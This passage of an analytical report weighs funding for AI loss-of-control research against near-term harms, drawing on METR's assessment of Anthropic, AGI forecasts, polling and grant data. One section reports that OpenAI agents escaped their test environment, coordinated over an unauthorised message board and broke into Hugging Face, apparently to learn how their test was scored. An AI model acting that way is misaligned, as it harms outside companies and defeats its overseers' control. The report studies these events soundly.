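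The third and fourth estimates come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when other companies are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public in October 2026, according to KSL's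 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The report also does not describe AI that improves itself without people. Anthropic's researchers mostly use its models as assistants. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR changed its mind several times about possible obstacles and had little confidence in that conclusion.

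Anthropic judged in August that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. A second METR report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evidence therefore supports the second premise for one important capability at one company, with considerable uncertainty about how much nearer it has come.

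### The Hugging Face intrusion

Success on tests has carried over to the world at least once, though sceptics often object that it may not. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents left the environment that was supposed to contain them and broke into the software platform Hugging Face.

OpenAI investigated the attack, and so did two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*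 (2026). The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

One can reasonably see this as a security failure. OpenAI ran agents with strong hacking skills in an environment they could escape, and the investigators' conclusion doesn't suggest that the agents sought power or wanted to hurt anyone. Repairing test environments might prevent the next such incident without solving any deep alignment problem.

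The researchers Axios cites doubt that better security would be enough, because more capable agents will be harder to contain. An agent could also do damage without a hostile goal if breaking into another company's computers helps with its task. But nobody has established to what extent OpenAI's training caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar cases.

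On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. The description is well supported, but whether there will be another warning depends on how quickly future agents become able to do far worse damage, which can't be judged from one incident. Hugging Face survived the attack, and a funder who already accepted that AI agents could hack a company has learned more about how well OpenAI contains its agents than about the chance of extinction.

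### Forecasts that differ by decades

In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in which year most of its panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

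The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which a company reaches when it would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect this in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The METR report influenced them more than any other evidence.

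AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. It asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption.

| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
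| Its superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | The same | Median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | 50 per cent chance by 2047 |

The institute's experts gave an 80 per cent chance that their panel would agree on AGI before 2100 and, if it did, a 25 per cent chance that it would do so by 2039. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore about 20 per cent. The median year, 2050, also assumes agreement before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40 per cent, not 50. These figures are rough, because multiplying the medians of two separate answers doesn't give the exact median of the combined answer.

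The wording of a question can also change the answer by decades. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could automate every task by 2047, but when asked about fully automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should have been close, and the gap suggests that the researchers had no settled view.

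Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the institute's panel and the AI Futures Project. Lifland and his co-authors also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI, and the institute's experts evidently thought AGI very unlikely so soon. They answered six months before METR's report, so some might give earlier dates now.

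Neither group's record settles the matter. The institute's panel has underestimated progress on particular tests, but its dates also depend on whether AI can master hundreds of occupations, which those tests don't measure. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in two years. Several of its latest calculations extend recent trends and mostly give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's report influenced more than one of them. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that there are "huge weaknesses" in using METR's time horizon to predict automated coding, since nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a programmer.

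Some people who take the danger very seriously think the group has gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that others are treating that date as the default. He also reports a more alarming forecast from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Funders can't get a reliable date by averaging such forecasts, but they can choose grants that would make sense if any of them were right.

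### How a nearer date changes the risk

A date for AGI is not a forecast of catastrophe. Over any given period,

**chance of catastrophe = chance that dangerous AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does**

Faster progress raises the first factor for the next five years. It may hardly change it for the whole century, because a system that arrives in 2030 instead of 2050 arrives before 2100 in both cases. The total risk then rises only if earlier arrival makes a catastrophe more likely, for example because people have less time to prepare.

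Suppose, to use invented numbers, that dangerous AI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century. If it arrives, the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if society has had twenty years to prepare and 15 per cent if it has had three. The total risk is then 4 per cent with twenty years and 12 per cent with three. The whole increase comes from the assumption that preparation works and takes time. If preparation achieved nothing, an earlier arrival would bring the danger nearer without making catastrophe more likely this century.

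The assumption is plausible, because laws take years to pass and companies can't install safeguards that nobody has invented. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on course to align a superhuman researcher by 2027, and expect that China could steal the instructions for training one. But Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, argues that the "enormous inertia" of the real world would delay any complete change in society. If he is right, society would have some time to respond even after a sudden advance in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower change.

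Direct estimates of the second factor are scarce and poor. AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. That is far too high to dismiss. But knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting how societies will respond to it, and the survey is now three years old. METR's measurements can't improve the estimate because they cover only what models can do, not what happens afterwards.

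### Whether there is still time for a grant to help

A nearer danger makes help more urgent but leaves too little time for some kinds of help. If a foundation spreads a grant evenly over five years from January 2027, and the decisive events happen at the end of 2027, it will have spent only a fifth of the money. Training new researchers and persuading several governments to sign a treaty each take more than a year.

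The foundation may still have good reason to fund slow projects even if the danger could come early. Suppose one project gives results within a year and does 10 units of good regardless of when the danger comes. Another takes four years and does 30 units of good if the danger comes after that, but none if it comes sooner. A funder who sees a 50 per cent chance of danger within four years should expect 15 units of good from the slower project and 10 from the faster one. She should choose the faster project only if she puts that chance above two-thirds.

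Mowshowitz wants plans that could work if the crucial events happen in 2027 but would not fail if they come later. The foundation might apply this by asking the team studying loss of control for a usable method within the first year and more thorough work after that. The fourth premise is true of some projects and false of others, even setting aside whether the research works.

### When "long-term" danger falls within a grant

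A five-year grant that starts in 2027 runs to the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in the first year. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts think AGI by 2031 is unlikely but don't rule it out. "Long-term" therefore no longer describes the difference between the two applicants. Even after both teams finish, the foundation and its advisers could still disagree about how likely a loss of control is, how bad it would be, and whether the study could have helped.

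The same progress also increases near-term harms. If AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028, as Lifland and his co-authors think quite possible, millions of people could lose their jobs within months. Anyone who cites that forecast as a reason to move money towards long-term risk is also predicting one of the largest near-term harms on record. The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed an existing company, and criminals could use similar skills against hospitals or banks. Some harms may be harder to see. In the institute's spring survey, 68 per cent of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years, although most thought its overall effect on the United States would be positive.

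Evidence of progress favours moving money to long-term work only if it raises the value of that work more than the value of near-term work. If both double, the better application in 2021 is still the better one. The hiring audit has become more important if more employers now let language models sort applicants, but it has also become harder to do well. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. If hiring software is updated as often, an audit that takes a year will describe a product that employers have already replaced, so the team should ask for money to repeat its tests on each new version.

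## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from near-term harms

The distraction hypothesis holds that public talk of extinction draws lawmakers, journalists and funders away from near-term harms. Nobody disputes the more direct trade-off, that a foundation which gives its last grant to a team studying loss of control has nothing left for a team auditing hiring algorithms. If the hypothesis is true, a campaign about extinction could hurt the audit team even if the two never competed for a grant.

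Crawford complained in 2016 that talk of extinction distracted from near-term harms, and the complaint became common in the summer of 2023, after the statement on extinction risk from AI. Most critics and most of their opponents stated their positions without supporting them.

### How extinction talk might crowd out other work

One essay from that summer did explain how the effect might come about. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, argued roughly as follows in the magazine Noema:

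1. People, researchers and governments can attend to only a few problems at once.
2. People take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a single problem can dominate public discussion.
3. A threat as frightening as extinction is likely to be that problem.
4. Laws and money follow attention, so work on surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs gets less of both.

That September, Richards told an interviewer that politicians remember only a few points from any briefing. He was sure extinction would be one of them, and thought it could replace a warning that models are too biased to use in mortgage decisions.

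The essay adds that laws against the two kinds of harm can conflict. A government might restrict the open release of models and training data to stop a rogue system from emerging, but that could make it harder for outsiders to inspect AI or for anyone to prevent a monopoly. This conflict would remain even if lawmakers had unlimited attention.

Richards and colleagues don't think the risk of extinction justifies drawing attention from near-term harms, because they consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, and each step towards automating their supply would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene. They don't want research on extinction risk to stop. Richards said he would have supported a statement that researchers need to consider extinction, but he objected to making it a global priority.

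The hypothesis that talk of extinction draws attention from near-term harms is hard to test because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without that talk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending on near-term harms rises from $100 million to $120 million while the news is covering extinction heavily. The rise alone doesn't refute the hypothesis. If spending would otherwise have reached $150 million, the talk has cost the field $30 million, but if it would have reached only $110 million, the talk has brought in $10 million.

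Talk of extinction could well increase attention to near-term harms, because worry about one AI harm may raise interest in others. A senator alarmed about extinction might hire an adviser on AI, who also drafts a bill on deepfakes. Talk of extinction might also draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI.

### What headlines about extinction do to readers

An experiment can supply the missing comparison, because a control group shows what people think without the headlines. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three such experiments with 10,800 people in total. The two political scientists registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to choose convenient ones after seeing the data. All three experiments followed the same steps:

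1. The researchers took real headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone.
2. One group read five items about existential risk, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines.
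3. Everyone rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

The rating questions changed between studies. In Study 1, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. They came to suspect that this "capability" question mixed up the chance of a harm with its size. So in Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain about likelihood (whether the harm would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

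The table shows how reading about extinction changed people's ratings of immediate risks, in points on the rating scale. A negative number means readers took immediate risks less seriously, as the distraction hypothesis predicts.

| Question about immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect (β) | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
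| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If none were true, chance would still put three or four p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the adjusted values account for the number of tests.

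Six of the seven effects are positive, but only the increase in Study 1 clearly survives the adjustment. In that study, people who read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm.

The exception is the largest effect in the table. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten. The adjusted P value of 0.051 just misses the threshold, which is a weak reason to doubt the result. A stronger reason is that the effect was small and in the opposite direction in Study 3, where a larger sample answered the same question. The 95 per cent interval for Study 3, calculated from the P value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. But Study 3 included no one from Britain, so the effect might still exist there.

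In Studies 1 and 3, the same headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but people in Study 3 still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

When the article came out, Arvind Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also thought the two camps' campaigns had often helped each other in Washington, although the camps were generally unwilling to work together.

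The experiments are much better evidence about readers' opinions than about budgets and laws. A reader can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a Senate committee that spends an hour on extinction can't spend the same hour on hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions after people had read five short items, not after months of coverage. They surveyed the public, whereas Richards was worried about what a politician remembers from a briefing.

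Even a lasting change in public opinion might not affect budgets, because people can believe in a danger without wanting politicians to put it first. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in the early summer of 2026. In the poll, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two. The remaining two per cent or so, who thought extinction likely and did include AI, made up roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the share among all voters.

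### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself closer to the safety camp, had already looked for signs of distraction outside surveys in late 2023. He considered five kinds of evidence and thought each was weak by itself.

Grunewald's evidence on policy was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, which followed months of talk about extinction, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at the international AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. He counted the summit as some evidence of crowding out, but gave it less weight than the executive order because an international meeting has good reason to concentrate on dangers that cross borders.

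He also studied Google searches since January 2022, estimating how interest in 14 topics changed with interest in existential risk once he had allowed for interest in AI generally. For ten topics he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, the other four changed as follows:

- Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.44 to −0.10).
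- Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02).
- Searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 (0.20 to 0.59).
- Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 (0.06 to 0.49).

These are fairly small changes. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations moves a topic from the 50th percentile of its usual range to the 62nd.

Grunewald warned that his model probably left out other causes, a problem known as confounding. For example, a copyright lawsuit might fill the news in a week when nobody was discussing extinction. In the model, interest in existential risk also slightly reduced searches for the safety researcher Paul Christiano, which is hard to explain except as noise or confounding. The two falls and the two rises are therefore equally poor evidence of whether talk of extinction distracts people from near-term harms.

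His third source was Twitter, where Bender, Narayanan and other critics gained followers faster during or soon after spring 2023. But journalists often quoted these critics as opponents of the extinction warnings, so new followers may have wanted to read about that argument rather than about biased algorithms.

The grants are more informative because the hypothesis is that near-term work will lose money. Grunewald compiled records of grants made by the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large American funders of AI ethics. For three organisations, he found grants from the same foundation both before and after talk of extinction entered the news.

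| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant | 2023 grant | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years | $114,000, then $443,000 |
| Ford to DAIR | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years | $333,000, then $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years | $100,000, then $175,000 |

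Ford made its two later grants in August 2023, well after the two open letters. In November, ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying over how many years.

Grunewald pointed out that foundations take months to decide on a grant and may take longer to change their priorities. Ford and MacArthur are also among the funders least likely to move money from social justice to superintelligence. Donors new to AI, with no settled cause, would be a better test, but his list included none. Still, the grants make an immediate collapse in funding very implausible.

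Grunewald learned little from his last comparison, with environmentalism. Campaigners seldom accuse people who fear climate catastrophe of distracting the public from habitat loss. He suspected that this was because few environmentalists care only about present harms, and that those few make the same complaint.

### What happened to policy after 2023

Donald Trump revoked the executive order, Grunewald's best evidence on policy, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the requirement that companies training the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government, as well as the order's programme on discrimination and workers.

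Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the next summit in the series Britain had begun. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to jobs, investment and AI in the public interest. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI.

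When talk of extinction lost favour in 2025, near-term harms also received less attention in Washington. One might have expected them to receive more if talk of extinction had been crowding them out. The new administration's dislike of both kinds of regulation explains more of what happened than competition between the two causes does. Mowshowitz even argues that the ethics camp has hurt efforts to address extinction risk, because officials who associate "safety" with that camp now refuse to listen to warnings about extinction.

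The strongest policy evidence that concern about extreme dangers displaces work on near-term harms comes from Britain. Its government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They wanted it to concentrate on the most serious risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks.

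Even this case is mixed, because the institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and images of child abuse, which are near-term harms. Ministers justified the change mainly on grounds of national security and crime, not human extinction.

American states have passed laws on both sides of the divide. Three of them took effect on 1 January 2026:

- California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which include incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
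- California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.
- Illinois' HB 3773 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants, and makes them tell people when they use it in hiring.

California's legislature passed both SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on chatbots, in September 2025, so a law on one doesn't have to take the place of a law on the other. Since May 2026 a federal law, the Take It Down Act, has also required online platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. These laws don't show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, but taken alone, they give little reason to suspect that near-term harms had lost their place on the agenda.

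### Jacob Coxon's resignation

All these laws date from before September 2026, when talk of extinction reached a far larger audience. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. His post drew more than 100 million views within days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*) and had passed 170 million by the following week, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar warning, his post drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's farewell to Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in its first two days.

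A post's view count overstates how many people read it, since one person can see it several times and many who see it don't read it. But television networks also interviewed Coxon, and senators of both parties responded. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a panic online when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction.

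Critics have since made the same complaint about press coverage. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the technology industry of persuading journalists to repeat "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish". He thinks hasty use of poorly made AI could kill many people, but says the press didn't write about that.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the intrusions by AI agents over the summer, including the one at Hugging Face, had produced only "a smattering of headlines", and that Coxon's resignation later drew orders of magnitude more attention. The available counts can't confirm this. Ground News, a site that groups news reports by story, lists 506 articles about Coxon under *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Says AI Labs 'Gambling With Our Lives'*, but there is no matching count for the intrusions. The view counts don't help either, because they compare Coxon only with other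 people who resigned.

Taken literally, "orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least a hundred, which would leave the intrusions with about five articles, and they certainly received more. The claim may still be true of public awareness, and Coxon's story may well have been much bigger.

But a large difference wouldn't show that one story displaced the other. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July, so Coxon can't have taken attention from it that summer. Narayanan and Kapoor give other reasons for the modest coverage: most people don't rank AI high among their concerns, hacks are in the news every day, and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. All three reasons would have applied even if nobody had ever warned of extinction.

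Coxon's resignation may have brought the intrusions to a larger audience. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints his posts, in which he calls the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, and PBS also described the incidents in its report on his resignation. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* quotes a vice president of the security company Quest Software, who said the posts and the hack had together changed what customers talked about, and that customers were now preparing to be hacked.

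In the same article, the chief executive of a company that sells compliance software to medical device makers said that about half his customers had raised worries about AI that week. He gave an injection of the wrong drug and a hacked database as examples of what an error could cause. These are near-term harms, and the talk of extinction seems to have prompted people to discuss them. Two executives' impressions are weak evidence, and both sell products that worried customers buy, but their accounts fit the rival hypothesis better than the distraction hypothesis.

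### What opinion polls found that September

Polls taken around Coxon's resignation show no collapse in concern about near-term harms. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said they were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from mid-September, found that people were concerned about losing jobs to AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* found that this worry was already growing in June.

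A proper test would compare answers to the same questions about near-term harms from similar samples just before and just after 8 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a similar comparison, but with a much vaguer question. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36 per cent in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so chance could easily explain the three-point rise. The question also doesn't distinguish people who fear extinction from people who fear for their jobs.

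Near-term grievances may even have made people more receptive to the warning about extinction. Lichtenberg points out that few people opposed data centres when earlier researchers resigned, but by September 2026 surveys found that at least 71 per cent of Americans opposed having one built near them. He thinks this prepared people to believe the worst about AI companies. By contrast, Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as two distinct channels. Lichtenberg's account rests mostly on timing, and the summer's intrusions happened in the same period.

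He also offers a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true and false warnings equally easily, so the number of people who saw Coxon's post is not evidence that he was right. That number may also make agreement look wider than it is.

Until September 2025, there was good reason to doubt that extinction would draw more attention than near-term harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and messages about extinction had the least in every demographic group. Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low even after the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when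 the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy groups that want the public to demand regulation, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work. Their results contradict the Noema essay's assumption that the most frightening threat will attract the most attention. Coxon's post, which got 170 million views, shows that extinction can sometimes attract the most attention. But attracting attention is easier than getting people to act, so the post doesn't show that Trippenbach and colleagues' advice to campaigners was wrong.

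### Whether better-grounded catastrophes lose out

Narayanan withdrew the distraction argument in 2025 but complained in 2026 that the media give extinction more attention than better-grounded concerns. The two positions are consistent because the concerns he has in mind now include pandemics and cyberattacks, which he and Kapoor want society to prepare for, as well as harms such as discrimination.

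Competition for attention is more plausible between extinction and other AI disasters, because the subjects are more alike. An editor who wants one article about how AI could end in disaster may choose extinction over a failure of the power grid, but would probably not drop an article about hiring software for either. The remedies for these disasters also differ. By September, according to Ground News, American legislators had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let Congress shut down models deemed dangerous. That power might stop a rogue system, but it would not repair hospital software or stockpile vaccines.

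There is little evidence so far that competition for attention has harmed the better-grounded causes. Governments were already neglecting pandemic preparedness when few politicians had heard of AI alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves credit effective altruists, many of whom also fear extinction from AI, with championing that cause. In September, Understanding AI reported that the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess and that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law before the new year. A bill that doesn't pass can still use up legislators' time, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

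Calling a subject a distraction also assumes that it deserves less attention than whatever it displaces. Moving some attention from cyberattacks to extinction would be an improvement if Hubinger is right that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade, but a waste if Richards and colleagues are right that the chance is tiny. For this reason, Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction was unimportant and that both sides should discuss the size of the risks instead. He goes a little too far, since people who agree about the risks could still disagree about which message gets a useful law passed.

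The distraction hypothesis matters more to someone planning a publicity campaign than to the foundation with its two applications, because a team can study how developers would notice a loss of control without generating any news coverage. A funder who fully accepts the hypothesis therefore has a reason to refuse money for advertisements about extinction, but hardly any reason to turn down the study.

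## Where the money and the researchers go, and what is neglected

A funder who thinks that loss of control and discrimination in hiring are equally serious and equally easy to reduce should usually give her next grant to whichever field has less money. In 2026 that appears to be near-term harms, because donors expect to give about $1.9 billion to AI safety this year, while the largest philanthropic programme on AI's social effects averages $100 million a year. But researchers publish about as many papers on near-term harms as on long-term risk, and near-term harms could be the better-resourced field if one also counts the people who remove harmful posts from social networks.

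### What AI safety funders gave and expect to give

Manifund, a small grant-making platform, maintains the fullest list of donors, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The table gives the bulletin's figures as of 1 November and takes the status of each 2026 figure from its notes.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Status of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Expected commitments |
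| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no list of grants published |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target, from a page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100M | Target; more than $60M raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommended grants, not all paid |
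| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected; no results published |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private information |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M | Estimates, some based on grants already made |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |

The totals add up the rows, so they count some money twice. For example, Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, which also makes grants. Manifund doesn't think such overlaps change the overall picture much.

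Coefficient Giving changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025. Its two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The $409 million includes only publicly listed grants from two funds, one for advanced AI and one for opportunities in global catastrophic risk generally. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) is a better basis for measuring growth because it covers technical safety, security and the training of new people in all three years. On that basis, Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it committed $352 million in August alone, and in September it was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year.

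However, Coefficient's commitments for 2026 include multi-year grants. Its $68 million for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, covers three years, and its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two. Both count in full towards 2026, though the recipients will spend much of the money later. The public lists showed only $287 million in grants for 2026 by mid-October, partly because they omitted $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

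Grants from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, are harder still to count. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published the recipients. The programme includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so some of the money will go to near-term harms. Even if all the funders together paid out only half of what Manifund expects, the field would still receive over 60 per cent more than in 2025.

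Manifund also mentions some company and government money. In October Nvidia committed computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years to UK work on the safety and security of AI agents, an average of $50 million a year. The Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute pools over £27 million from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

### What foundations have promised for near-term harms

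The pledges on the other side are older but harder to turn into yearly figures. In November 2023 ten philanthropies announced that they were "collectively contributing more than $200 million", according to Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, but they didn't say over what period. *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative*, from Open Society Foundations, another member of the group, describes the $200 million as already invested in the field. If so, much of the pledge was not new money.

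Six of the ten foundations also belong to Humanity AI, a coalition that the MacArthur Foundation and nine others launched in October 2025 with a pledge of $500 million over five years. Some grants may count towards both pledges, so adding the two together could overstate the total.

| Date | Programme | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Ten philanthropies | More than $200M | Pledged or already invested; no period given |
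| October 2025 | Humanity AI | $500M over five years | Pledged |
| May 2026 | Humanity AI's pooled fund | $8M | Awarded |
| September 2026 | Humanity AI's open call | $10M | Promised; applications closed in October |
| Since December 2025 | OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund | $50M | Awarded |
| 2026 | The same fund | $50M | Committed |

Humanity AI has started slowly. It announced its first pooled grants, totalling more than $18 million, on 12 May 2026 (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026), but $10 million of that was for an open call that had not yet begun. Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title lists the rest: $500,000 each for ten organisations, including DAIR, and $3 million for a project on giving communities a say in how AI is used. The coalition did not name its first executive director until late July (Omidyar Network,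 *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society*, 2026). By comparison, Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation.

The pooled fund is only part of what the coalition spends, because its members also make their own grants towards the $500 million. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* describes one set of these grants. But the full $500 million overstates spending on near-term harms, since the coalition's subjects include education and the arts, and some of its grants will promote good uses of AI.

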